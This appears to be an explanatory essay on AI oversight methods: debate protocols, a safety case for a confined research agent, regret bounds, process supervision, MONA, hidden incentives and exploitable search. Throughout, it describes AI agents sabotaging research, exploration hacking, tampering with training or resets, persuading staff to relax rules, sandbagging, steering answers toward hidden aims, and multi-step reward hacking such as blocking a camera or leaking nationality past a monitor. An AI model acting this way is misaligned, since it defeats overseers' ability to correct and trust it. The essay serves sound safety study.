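A single debate over d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/s^d. With s = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and about 300 debates would expose the false answer 99% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each question separately, so it would also cover the claimants with the rare illness, as long as the human judgements at the end were right. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people questions and can't analyse how they reach their answers.

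### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument needs four claims:

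1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher fraction, ε.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at rate ε.

To show that training reaches the right equilibrium, a developer would first prove that suitable debaters could exist, and then show that training had converged, and not to something worse. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn it, and training can't reinforce an argument that is never used. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. A commenter on UK AISI's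 forum version of the sketch argued that a complete solution would have to make an AI system reveal anything it knew that people could verify, which might be almost as hard as alignment itself.

Even with willing debaters, a good strategy can exist without being easy to learn. Earlier theory mostly treats the judge's way of deciding as known, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn it from one verdict at a time. In some of the paper's constructed problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These problems don't show that ordinary debate training fails, but they do show that the safety case needs more than a proof that an honest equilibrium exists.

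The error rate ε′ depends on whether debate gives the same answers as the full tree of arguments, and whether the full tree's answers are true. Protocols such as prover-estimator debate address the first condition. For the second, Buhl and colleagues worry about arguments that use the same word in different senses in different branches, which a judge who sees only one branch can't notice. The second condition also depends on good human judgement. They expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, but not systematic errors, and they admit that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough.

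Lechner and colleagues found that even a few misjudged debates can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant m greater than 1, they construct problems that a learner with a perfect judge can master after m mistakes, but where k misjudged rounds force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. With m = 20 and k = 50, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants, compared with about 100 from the comparable formula for ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly. In these problems, a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates can train a system that is wrong far more than 1% of the time.

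Debate may not help all judges equally. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. People corrected their judgements and weaker AI models did not. Judges who started less confident gained more. The difference between people and models matters for the safety case because people couldn't judge every debate, so Buhl and colleagues plan to use an AI simulation of human judges. A simulation that reproduced people's first impressions but not their changes of mind would give the debaters the wrong reward.

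While the agent is in use, every action goes to debate, on a question such as whether it is the right next step for answering the research question, and the developer retrains the agent after every k actions. If the agent starts behaving differently in its new surroundings, this retraining should soon correct it. However, the questions that judges face can change too. A commenter on the forum worried that people judging debates would face kinds of questions they had never considered and might judge poorly. One of the researchers replied that they hoped to design protocols that report uncertainty when questions move too far from what people judge well.

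The step from separate answers to a total depends on the last claim, that the setting tolerates the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could, then argue that the agent can't do enough harm with the few errors it can make. In the forum discussion, one of them agreed that this was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might tamper with its own training or persuade staff to relax the rules, which would remove the set-up that limited the harm.

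### The low-stakes condition and the regret bound

The sketch takes its idea of a tolerant setting from a 2021 essay by Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most value that one decision can lose, and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

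Suppose the worst decision the benefits agency could make on a claim would cost £10,000, and its yearly budget is £5 billion. If it retrains its caseworkers every evening, after 4,000 decisions, ρk is £40 million, or 0.8% of the budget. If it retrains them once a year, ρk is £10 billion, and the setting is no longer low-stakes. The £10,000 covers only financial harm. If a wrong refusal could lead to someone's death, ρ is much larger.

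Regret is the difference between the total value the system achieves and what an aligned system would have achieved. For T decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term covers losses while training adapts to new circumstances. The second covers the errors that remain at equilibrium, with each error counted as a loss of the full ρ. The table shows both terms for k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, in units of ρ and ignoring constants. The last column gives the loss if every decision were as bad as possible.

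| Decisions, T | Catching up, k√T | Remaining errors, ε′T | Worst case, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

For 10,000 decisions, the first term alone equals the worst case, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound becomes more useful over longer periods because √T grows more slowly than T. The second term grows in proportion to T, as does the lean in the agency's payments.

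The second term, ε′T, overtakes the first, k√T, when T exceeds (k/ε′)². Here that is 100,000², or ten billion decisions. The agency, with a million claims a year, would take 10,000 years to make that many. A company whose AI systems took a hundred million actions a day would take 100 days. After that, retraining more often makes little difference, and only a lower error rate can reduce the bound substantially.

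### Ten errors in a run, fifty across five

Because the bound is so loose over short periods, the sketch's main argument is based on the number of errors instead. If the research agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, the developer should expect ten errors. If effective sabotage requires 50 errors, and errors occur independently, the chance of that many in one run is less than one in a billion billion.

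Now suppose the errors from different runs add up. After four runs, the developer should expect 40 errors, with about a 7% chance that the total has reached 50. That chance rises to about half after five runs and more than 90% after six, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. The safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on whether errors from one run can combine with errors from another.

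It also depends on errors being independent within a run. An average of ten errors per run could mean 1,000 errors in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. The chance that a given run reaches 50 errors is then 1%, far higher than if errors were independent. This could happen if the agent occasionally misunderstood a question and then took hundreds of actions based on that misunderstanding.

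Correlated errors also weaken repeated debate. Before anyone uses the agent's paper, a checking model debates it n times, and the paper has to pass every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, ten debates would all miss it about one time in a thousand. If the debaters or judges share a blind spot, repeating the debate may not help, because all ten can miss the same flaw.

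Resetting the datacentre should keep errors from building up across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each is the same underlying system and could predict what the others would do. Errors can also build up more simply, through the papers the company keeps from earlier runs. If 50 papers each make the same dangerous research direction look slightly more promising, the effects can add up in the company's plans even though no agent remembers the previous papers.

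Buhl and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that debates over whether a paper contains false claims may miss statements that are true but subtly misleading, and that the agent could use such statements for sabotage over a long period. Debating the actions that produced the paper might help somewhat. But they say other methods may be needed for errors that are individually innocuous and cumulatively harmful, and suggest looking for suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods. (A related problem is exploitable search, in which a system serves a hidden aim by choosing among answers that all score well.)

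Small biases can build up even within one debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can win by choosing accurate evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked about the cause. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its estimate slightly in every round, always towards the same hidden message. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, and the verdict hardly changes, but the hidden message becomes clearer as the debate goes on.

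The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. As with the agency's payments, a steady bias is easier to see over a longer series, so a longer window can reveal a smaller bias, though it gives the judge more work. This is encouraging because it turns a check on single steps into a check on their sum. But it applies within one debate, and the judge must be able to compare each estimate with a correct figure. A debate over whether the agency should ask the roofer for a second doctor's letter has no such figure, and it doesn't cover the letters requested from other claimants.

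### Harm that the training objective leaves out

All these calculations concern wrong answers. The low-stakes argument assumes a perfect training objective, and ε′ allows for a certain fraction of mistakes. In the sketch, a mistake is an incorrect answer, so a correct answer that helps produce a bad combined result counts as a success.

At the benefits agency, let r(aᵢ) be the score that training gives decision aᵢ. The bound can apply to the gap between the caseworkers' total score, r(a₁) + … + r(a_N), and the best total they could have achieved. If the score depends only on whether each decision was reasonable given the file, a caseworker loses no score by asking for a second doctor's letter when the case is doubtful. After 300,000 reasonable requests, many of the sickest claimants may have given up, even though the caseworkers have a perfect score, an error rate of zero and no regret.

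No improvement in debate would change this result, not even Li and colleagues' stronger guarantee for each question. The agency would have to include the missing value in the objective, for example by penalising requests that make eligible people give up. The judge would then need information about the agency as a whole. The ten research teams that all followed the same good advice face the same difficulty.

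Buhl and colleagues don't claim to cover cases like these. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, and they list as an open problem how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. They also say their argument is not strong with current techniques.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a bounded error rate could be valuable in confined settings. An agent in a sealed datacentre has few ways to affect the outside world, and staff can discard any paper that fails checks. If early, highly capable systems could do alignment research under these conditions, they might help people prepare for systems that no datacentre could safely confine. For high-stakes settings, where even a few errors could be disastrous, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any, but they are far from confident that this would work.

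A bounded error rate would also help an institution with a less confined system. It would prevent some harm, since a claimant wrongly refused an allowance suffers whatever happens to the total. It would also help investigators find the cause when a total goes wrong. If the agency knew that its caseworkers made at most 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and then found that 100,000 eligible people had received nothing, wrong decisions could explain at most 1% of those cases. Investigators could then examine what the correct decisions had in common instead of searching single files for errors.

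## Step-by-step approval and aims pursued across many tasks

The calculations about debate count each correct answer as a success, regardless of the combined effect of many such answers. An AI system with an aim of its own could therefore pursue it through answers that are all correct. One response is to check smaller pieces of work, as process supervision does by rewarding each step. A later method, MONA, also stops training from rewarding a step for what it makes possible later. Both methods work within a single task. For aims that span thousands of separate tasks, researchers have proposed making the system choose at random among acceptable answers.

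### How a step gets its score

Training a model to judge individual steps requires labelled examples. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes how annotators in mathematics read the question, a standard solution and the model's solution, then mark the first step with a significant error. An error is significant if the reasoning is wrong, or if nobody could reach the right answer without revising that step. Steps before the marked step count as correct, and steps after it count as incorrect.

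Once a model has learned from these labels, researchers can score a whole solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step is correct, as Lightman and colleagues did. If each of 20 steps scores 0.98, the solution scores about 0.67. If every step scores 1, the solution also scores 1, however long it is.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared rewards for steps (process feedback) with rewards for final answers (outcome feedback). Outcome feedback needed fewer labels and was enough to get the answers right, but process feedback, or something close to it, helped get the reasoning right too. They generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues strengthened the case for process feedback in mathematics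 a year later.

More recent work suggests that step judges don't transfer easily to other problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail on maths problems harder than those in two standard sets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), when a system also looks things up, a step can be logical but unsupported by the text it found, so the judge has to check both logic and support.

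*BioPRM* (2026) applies the idea to biology laboratory protocols, and assesses the whole protocol as well as each step. This is sensible when correct steps don't guarantee a correct whole, but it still covers only one protocol at a time. AI agents' individual actions are often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that researchers have to estimate a step's correctness from the task's eventual outcome. MONA's experiments give a reason to be wary of that practice.

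### Plans that span several steps

Rewarding each step doesn't stop a system from planning across several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that a system trained this way learns to follow a process that both looks good and leads to a high final score. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and depends on at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. This resembles a composition gap inside one task, except that training encourages it.

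Suppose the agency trains a caseworker to write a checklist of what a claimant must show and then decide a claim, and a reviewer marks the decision against the checklist. A thorough checklist scores 1.0, but it is hard to satisfy, so the decision scores only 0.6. A thin checklist scores 0.9, and the decision scores 1.0. Ordinary training is based on the total score, so it favours the thin checklist, with 1.9 against 1.6.

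MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It compares only the scores for the first step, 1.0 and 0.9, and so favours the thorough checklist. Nobody has to realise that thin checklists make the second step too easy. In situation sᵢ, ordinary training looks for the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of later rewards

while MONA looks for the action that maximises

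rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is an approver's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn actions whose benefits come later, but only if the approver expects those benefits.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state and rewards but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the approver about the current step, but it gains nothing by setting up a later deception. The researchers also show that the method needn't make a system weak. If the approver had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the approver instead forecast how well an expert would finish the task from each point, the agent would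 score at least as well as the expert.

### What happened in MONA's tests

The Google DeepMind researchers built three small environments in which cheating took more than one step. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests that were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model writing the tests learned to make them correct but very easy. Its code scored well on these tests and badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The researchers repeated each method ten times. They had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it, and they believe this affected how it learned.

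In the second test, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, which showed that nationality was still affecting its decisions. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the same change made little difference to its score.

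In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's scoring, so that it rewarded the model for using nationality in the summary, but the result was much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The loan test is therefore better evidence about the effect of a short planning horizon than about what a system learns under pressure from a monitor.

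The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original researchers' released figures for a neural network trained on this task and adds an experiment in which the approver is a trained model.

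| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their estimates as the approval. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat at it. His pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

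Farquhar and colleagues found one change that did bring cheating back. In the loan test, they had a frozen copy of the decision model finish each task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality, because approval now rewarded whatever improved the final result. Estimating the value of an agent's steps from eventual outcomes, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes, has the same weakness. It saves people from having to judge the steps, but MONA's protection comes from that human judgement.

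### An approver who foresees combined effects

MONA's protection therefore depends on where the approval comes from. In the safest version, approvers credit a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that approvers should often predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task. Approvers could also consult better forecasters, for example by opening a prediction market. But traders in the loan test might notice that a summary gave away the applicant's nationality, expect a high score and bid up the price. The approver would then reward the leak without knowing about it.

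None of these approvers considers the aggregate unless someone asks them to. At the benefits agency, an approver might predict that a second doctor's letter would make a doubtful claim easier to decide, and might be right 300,000 times. If the approver also knew that one claimant in a hundred gives up when asked for a second letter, they could lower their approval of every request to account for the roughly 3,000 people whom the requests drive away. A threshold, such as the number of appeals the agency can hear in a day, is harder to handle because the approver would need a running count. MONA lets the approver take such effects into account but gives them no way to find out what the effects are.

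MONA would also have trouble learning a move like the one AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. No human approver would have predicted that move's value. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to avoid harmful strategies that nobody understands. In early 2025, they advised developers to monitor then-current systems more closely instead of training them with MONA.

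MONA also doesn't prevent harmful single steps. It removes one incentive for longer schemes but doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them. An agent might still find a scheme by accident, or pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

The researchers also tried to test cooperation between agents, which matters when many systems contribute to one total. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents tried such deals under ordinary training but never settled on one, so the test couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented stable deals.

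### Systems that gain by changing their future inputs

Removing an incentive from one training run may not remove it from everything a company does with the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can raise their scores by changing their later inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by learning what readers like. It can also improve if readers become easier to predict, because their interests change or the less predictable ones leave. Each recommendation could look reasonable while the readership as a whole changed.

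Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it. They designed two simple tests to see which changes to a learning method reveal an incentive. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25. The program would score better by distorting one prediction to make later ones easier, which its designers don't want.

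The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning method to count only the current round, so an agent that behaves as they intended will defect.

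Standard methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then kept the scoring rule the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the tests. Some learners happened to sacrifice present reward for future reward, did better as a result, and got copied.

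Q-learning, a common method, failed in three of five runs without any copying, and in those runs the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

These results matter for MONA because they show that a learner set up to be short-sighted may not stay that way. If the agency trained every caseworker with MONA and then kept the versions with the best year-end figures, it would be selecting for long-term effects even if no caseworker aimed at them.

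Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one invests in the future, another gets the benefit. This brought failures close to the normal level in both tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and very frequent copying. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the change in readers into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how large it would be in a real service.

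Context swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. A company can run many copies of a simulation, but its systems all act in the same economy. If every region's caseworkers send claimants to the same doctors, moving the caseworkers between regions doesn't separate them from the effects of their earlier requests.

### Many acceptable answers and one hidden aim

A system may also have an aim that its current task does not reward. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), a forum post, Pfau and Irving of UK AISI consider what such a system could do if every answer were checked perfectly. They had earlier argued that debate can limit the harm from wrong answers in low-stakes settings, but many tasks have a large number of right answers. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to task x, and S is a hidden reward, the system can choose the acceptable answers with the highest S while keeping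 its average R close to the best it could achieve. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem.

Suppose a city's AI purchasing assistant places 10,000 orders a year. For each order, four suppliers meet the specification at the same price, and a reviewer would approve any of them. If the assistant chose at random, each supplier would get 2,500 orders on average, with a standard deviation of about 43. If it aimed to make one supplier, Alder, dominate the market, it could give Alder all 10,000. The reviewer would approve every order, and would find nothing to correct by checking any one of them more carefully.

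This is steered drift, in which a system chooses among acceptable actions because of their combined effect. The assistant could produce the same total through unsteered drift, without any aim, by taking the first supplier on an alphabetical list. The city might lose its other three suppliers either way, and an auditor couldn't tell from the totals alone which kind of drift had occurred.

Unsteered and steered drift respond differently to change. If the city reversed its list, an assistant that takes the first name would switch to another supplier, while one steering orders to Alder would stay with Alder. If the city limited Alder to 40% of orders, the first assistant would take the next name after reaching the limit. The second might look for a way to help Alder that the limit didn't cover. An institution can therefore often correct unsteered drift with one fixed rule, but when drift is steered,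 it has to expect the system to respond to the rule.

Pfau and Irving describe an AI system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run first but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replied that this is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A reviewer comparing two sets of advice would prefer the one that mentioned the overlooked problem, if they could recognise it. The commenter thought the central case was an answer that does well on everything people can check but also subtly serves another aim.

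One author replied that research sabotage can still differ from sandbagging in two ways. A harmful answer may be easy for a model to find but hard for anyone to explain to a person. Harm may also depend on a series of answers, where the reviewer of the latest one can't see the earlier ones or has too many to consider. The second case is close to a composition gap, and better criticism of individual answers wouldn't remove it.

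### A game that rewards variety

If the assistant chose suppliers at random, it couldn't favour Alder. Developers could simply reward randomness, but Pfau and Irving see two problems with this. Finding the most random policy that still scores well is usually too hard to compute. And a system that falls short of it can become more random in ways that don't matter, for example by varying the names of variables in a program. They propose a game between two AI players instead:

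1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can give an answer with a similar score that his rule accepts.

Bob's rule needn't have anything to do with harm. With four equally good suppliers, his best approach is to accept one and label the other three evil. If Alice always chooses Alder, Bob accepts only Birch and wins every round. If Alice chooses any supplier less than a quarter of the time, Bob can accept only that one and win more than three-quarters of the rounds. Alice does best by choosing each supplier equally often, which wins her a quarter of the rounds whatever Bob does. With m equally good answers, she gives each one with probability 1/m. Training on this game would therefore remove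 the preference for Alder even if nobody knew about it.

This is enough for the city, where every supplier is acceptable and only the pattern does harm. But some high-scoring answers may be bad in themselves. For these, Pfau and Irving add the symmetric solutions assumption, which is that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible score. This would hold if bad answers were good answers with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. If each bad answer has its own good partner, at least half of the high-scoring answers are good. Alice is equally likely to choose any of them, so she gives a good answer at least half the time.

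The bound is one-half because the assumption guarantees only one good answer for each bad one, and the game doesn't identify which is which. If 99% of high-scoring answers were good, Alice would give a good answer 99% of the time. The guarantee also requires each bad answer to have a different good partner. If repairing nine bad answers gave the same good answer each time, choosing evenly among the ten would give a good answer only a tenth of the time. Pfau and Irving say that more detailed work would have to define "near".

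How much such a bound helps depends on how the harm combines. If a hidden plan needs the same flaw in each of 20 programs, and each program independently has a one-half chance of containing it, the plan succeeds about one time in a million. If each flawed program does separate damage, the bound allows ten of the 20 to be flawed on average. Random choice is therefore much more useful against plans that require coordination than against harm that adds up.

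The equilibrium also assumes unlimited computing power, in which case the game gives the same result as rewarding randomness directly. To make the game practical, Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules he can express in a short prompt. An answer would count as evil if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. Short prompts can't describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so that kind of variety wouldn't affect the game. The method adds the risk that Alice and Bob might collude if they shared a misaligned aim.

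### Would the game reward bad behaviour?

A commenter objected that restricting Bob's rules could make matters worse. If his rules detected harmful answers well and Alice naturally gave only good ones, Bob could reverse a rule so that it labelled good answers "evil" and accepted harmful ones. Alice would then lose every round if she gave only good answers, and would do better by giving harmful ones about half the time. The commenter saw no way to change the game so that it almost never rewarded harmful answers.

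One of the authors replied that in the ideal version, which draws answers in proportion to their scores, almost all the answers would be good, so a policy of always being good would already be close to the equilibrium. The commenter answered that this relied on the ideal randomness that restricting Bob's rules was meant to avoid. The author agreed that the restricted game was significantly different, but argued that reversed rules wouldn't matter much, because Bob prefers narrow rules and an answer that served many harmful aims at once would usually look bad and score poorly.

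The author then separated three goals. The easiest is to make Alice cover nearly all the reasonable options. A harder one is to stop her from serving the same side aim in task after task. The hardest is to make harmful answers of every kind rare. The author doubted that the game's assumptions would hold for this last goal when the harm is a security flaw in code. This narrows the claim considerably, but the second goal matters most for steered drift, since the effects of a hidden aim that changes from task to task don't accumulate.

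Ryan, a commenter, preferred to keep the system close to human behaviour. A person would take over partway through some of the AI's answers and finish them as well and as safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these endings, and training would penalise the AI for departing from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the AI's probabilities P and the human probabilities Q is

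D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

If human buyers divide the city's orders equally among the four suppliers, an assistant that always chooses Alder receives a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39, per order, and one that chooses equally receives none. This works well against steering. But suppose human buyers already choose Alder 70% of the time out of habit and each of the others 10% of the time. The penalty is then zero for copying them, about 0.36 for always choosing Alder, and about 0.43 for choosing equally. It discourages an even division slightly more than it discourages giving Alder everything, so it would tend to preserve unsteered drift that people had started.

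One of the post's authors also objected that Ryan's proposal would limit the AI to human ability and require people to keep supplying new examples during training. The author was considering AI research done by systems about as capable as people or more so, where developers may lack both the people and the time. If capable people were readily available, the author could imagine preferring Ryan's method. A benefits agency usually has experienced caseworkers, so the objection is much weaker there.

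The post reports no experiments with the game, but one reply describes a possible test. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game. If the rate of flawed code soon returned to normal, the reply's author would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

### Omissions that every acceptable answer shares

Choosing at random among acceptable answers can change a total only if those answers differ in ways that affect it. Random choice would stop the city's assistant from favouring Alder, whether the cause was a hidden aim or an alphabetical list. But if all four suppliers bought their steel from the same foundry, the city would depend on that foundry however the assistant divided the orders.

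Step-by-step checks are particularly likely to miss omissions, because a missing item isn't a wrong step. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) addresses this in medical notes by scoring the completeness of each problem's entry separately from its steps. In one example, an entry for neck strain that left out an MRI scan got a completeness score of about 0.11. Such a score helps only if the people who trained the checker knew what a complete entry should contain.

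Suppose the benefits agency scores plans for handling claims by the number of days they take. Contacting people who have stopped answering letters adds a week, so none of the ten top-scoring plans includes it. The better plan, which does include it, scores too low to be a partner to any of the ten, so the symmetric solutions assumption fails. A caseworker that chose among the ten at random could no longer use the choice to serve a hidden aim, but it would also never contact these people. The agency would have to change its scoring to reach them, and someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

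## Whether an assisted overseer could judge the total

The benefits agency might still notice the people who stop answering letters if it looked beyond individual claims. The minister could ask what combined effect the agency's million decisions have had, and have AI assistants use amplification or debate to answer.

For assisted oversight of the total to work, people must agree on what a good total would be. Records of what happened must exist and be available to the overseer. The people who judge the smallest questions must not make systematic errors, and someone must be able to combine their answers correctly. A person with authority must also want the final answer and act on it.

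### A tree of questions about a million claims

Suppose the minister asks an overseer whether this year's decisions got the allowance to nearly everyone who qualified. With amplification, the work could go like this:

1. The overseer can't answer from any one file, so she asks her assistants how many claimants received nothing, how many of those qualified, and what went wrong for them.
2. The assistant that has to find out how many qualified sorts the unpaid claims into refusals, claims still waiting, and claims that the agency closed because the claimant stopped replying.
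3. Another assistant takes the closed claims and asks what the agency last sent. A database search shows that caseworkers requested a second doctor's letter in 300,000 cases, and that 3,000 of those claimants never replied.
4. At the bottom of the tree, a reader opens one of the 3,000 files and judges whether that claimant qualified. Readers do this for 300 files picked at random and find that 240 did.
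5. The answers go back up. If 80% of the sample qualified, about 2,400 of the 3,000 did, give or take about 130 for the luck of the sample.

Nobody reads more than one file or a few short answers, but the overseer learns something that no single file contains. She can also ask what the figures might leave out, so that an assistant can raise a problem she hadn't considered.

If every question splits into ten, a tree with four levels of splitting ends in 10,000 small questions. Training avoids the need to write them all out each time. If H is the person and Xₙ is the assistant after n cycles of training, then

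Xₙ₊₁ learns to predict the answers of H working with copies of Xₙ

The first assistant, X₀, can answer only the smallest questions. X₁ can answer questions one level up, and after four cycles the assistant can answer the overseer's question directly. But each assistant inherits the mistakes of the one before. If an answer is right only when all ten of its sub-answers are right, and each of those has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is wrong about 10% of the time. An answer one level further up is wrong about 63% of the time. Errors accumulate less in counts, because when one reader wrongly includes a claimant and another wrongly leaves one out, the two mistakes partly offset each other.

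A debate would be quicker. One debater argues that the decisions served claimants well, and the second is rewarded for finding the best evidence that they didn't. If both play well, the second debater should raise the 3,000 silent claimants first. But one file can't settle how many of them qualified, so the debaters would have to argue about the sample and how it was chosen.

The agency's tree looks easy partly because the example already includes the problem to look for. The toy tests of amplification did not show whether people can split up real tasks this well.

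### Agreeing on what a good total would be

If 600,000 of the million claimants qualified, the 2,400 who gave up are 0.4% of them. The minister might call that a success and a charity for disabled people might call it a scandal, even if they agreed on every figure. Assistants could split the question of whether 0.4% is too many into smaller questions, but some of those would still be about how much a person's hardship should count against the cost of preventing it.

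Großmann distinguishes three difficulties in saying what an AI system should aim for: deciding what the target should be, finding out what others really want and what actions will lead to, and coping with a target that changes. Assistants can help most with the second. He argues that people should fix the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. Otherwise, they can call almost any harmful result unintended afterwards. The agency could do this by stating in January how many eligible people it would accept losing, then asking the overseer in December whether it had lost more.

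Changing values are harder to deal with. An AI system's actions can alter the values by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". After ten years of second letters, the public might assume that anyone who doesn't send one isn't really ill. An overseer who asked the public at that point could report an improvement even though just as many sick people were giving up. Keeping the old standard alongside the new one would at least reveal the change.

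Some researchers would use principles produced by a fair process, so that people needn't agree on values first. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Defining one is less of a problem for the agency, which applies law that a parliament has already passed, than for effects that cross borders or that no law mentions.

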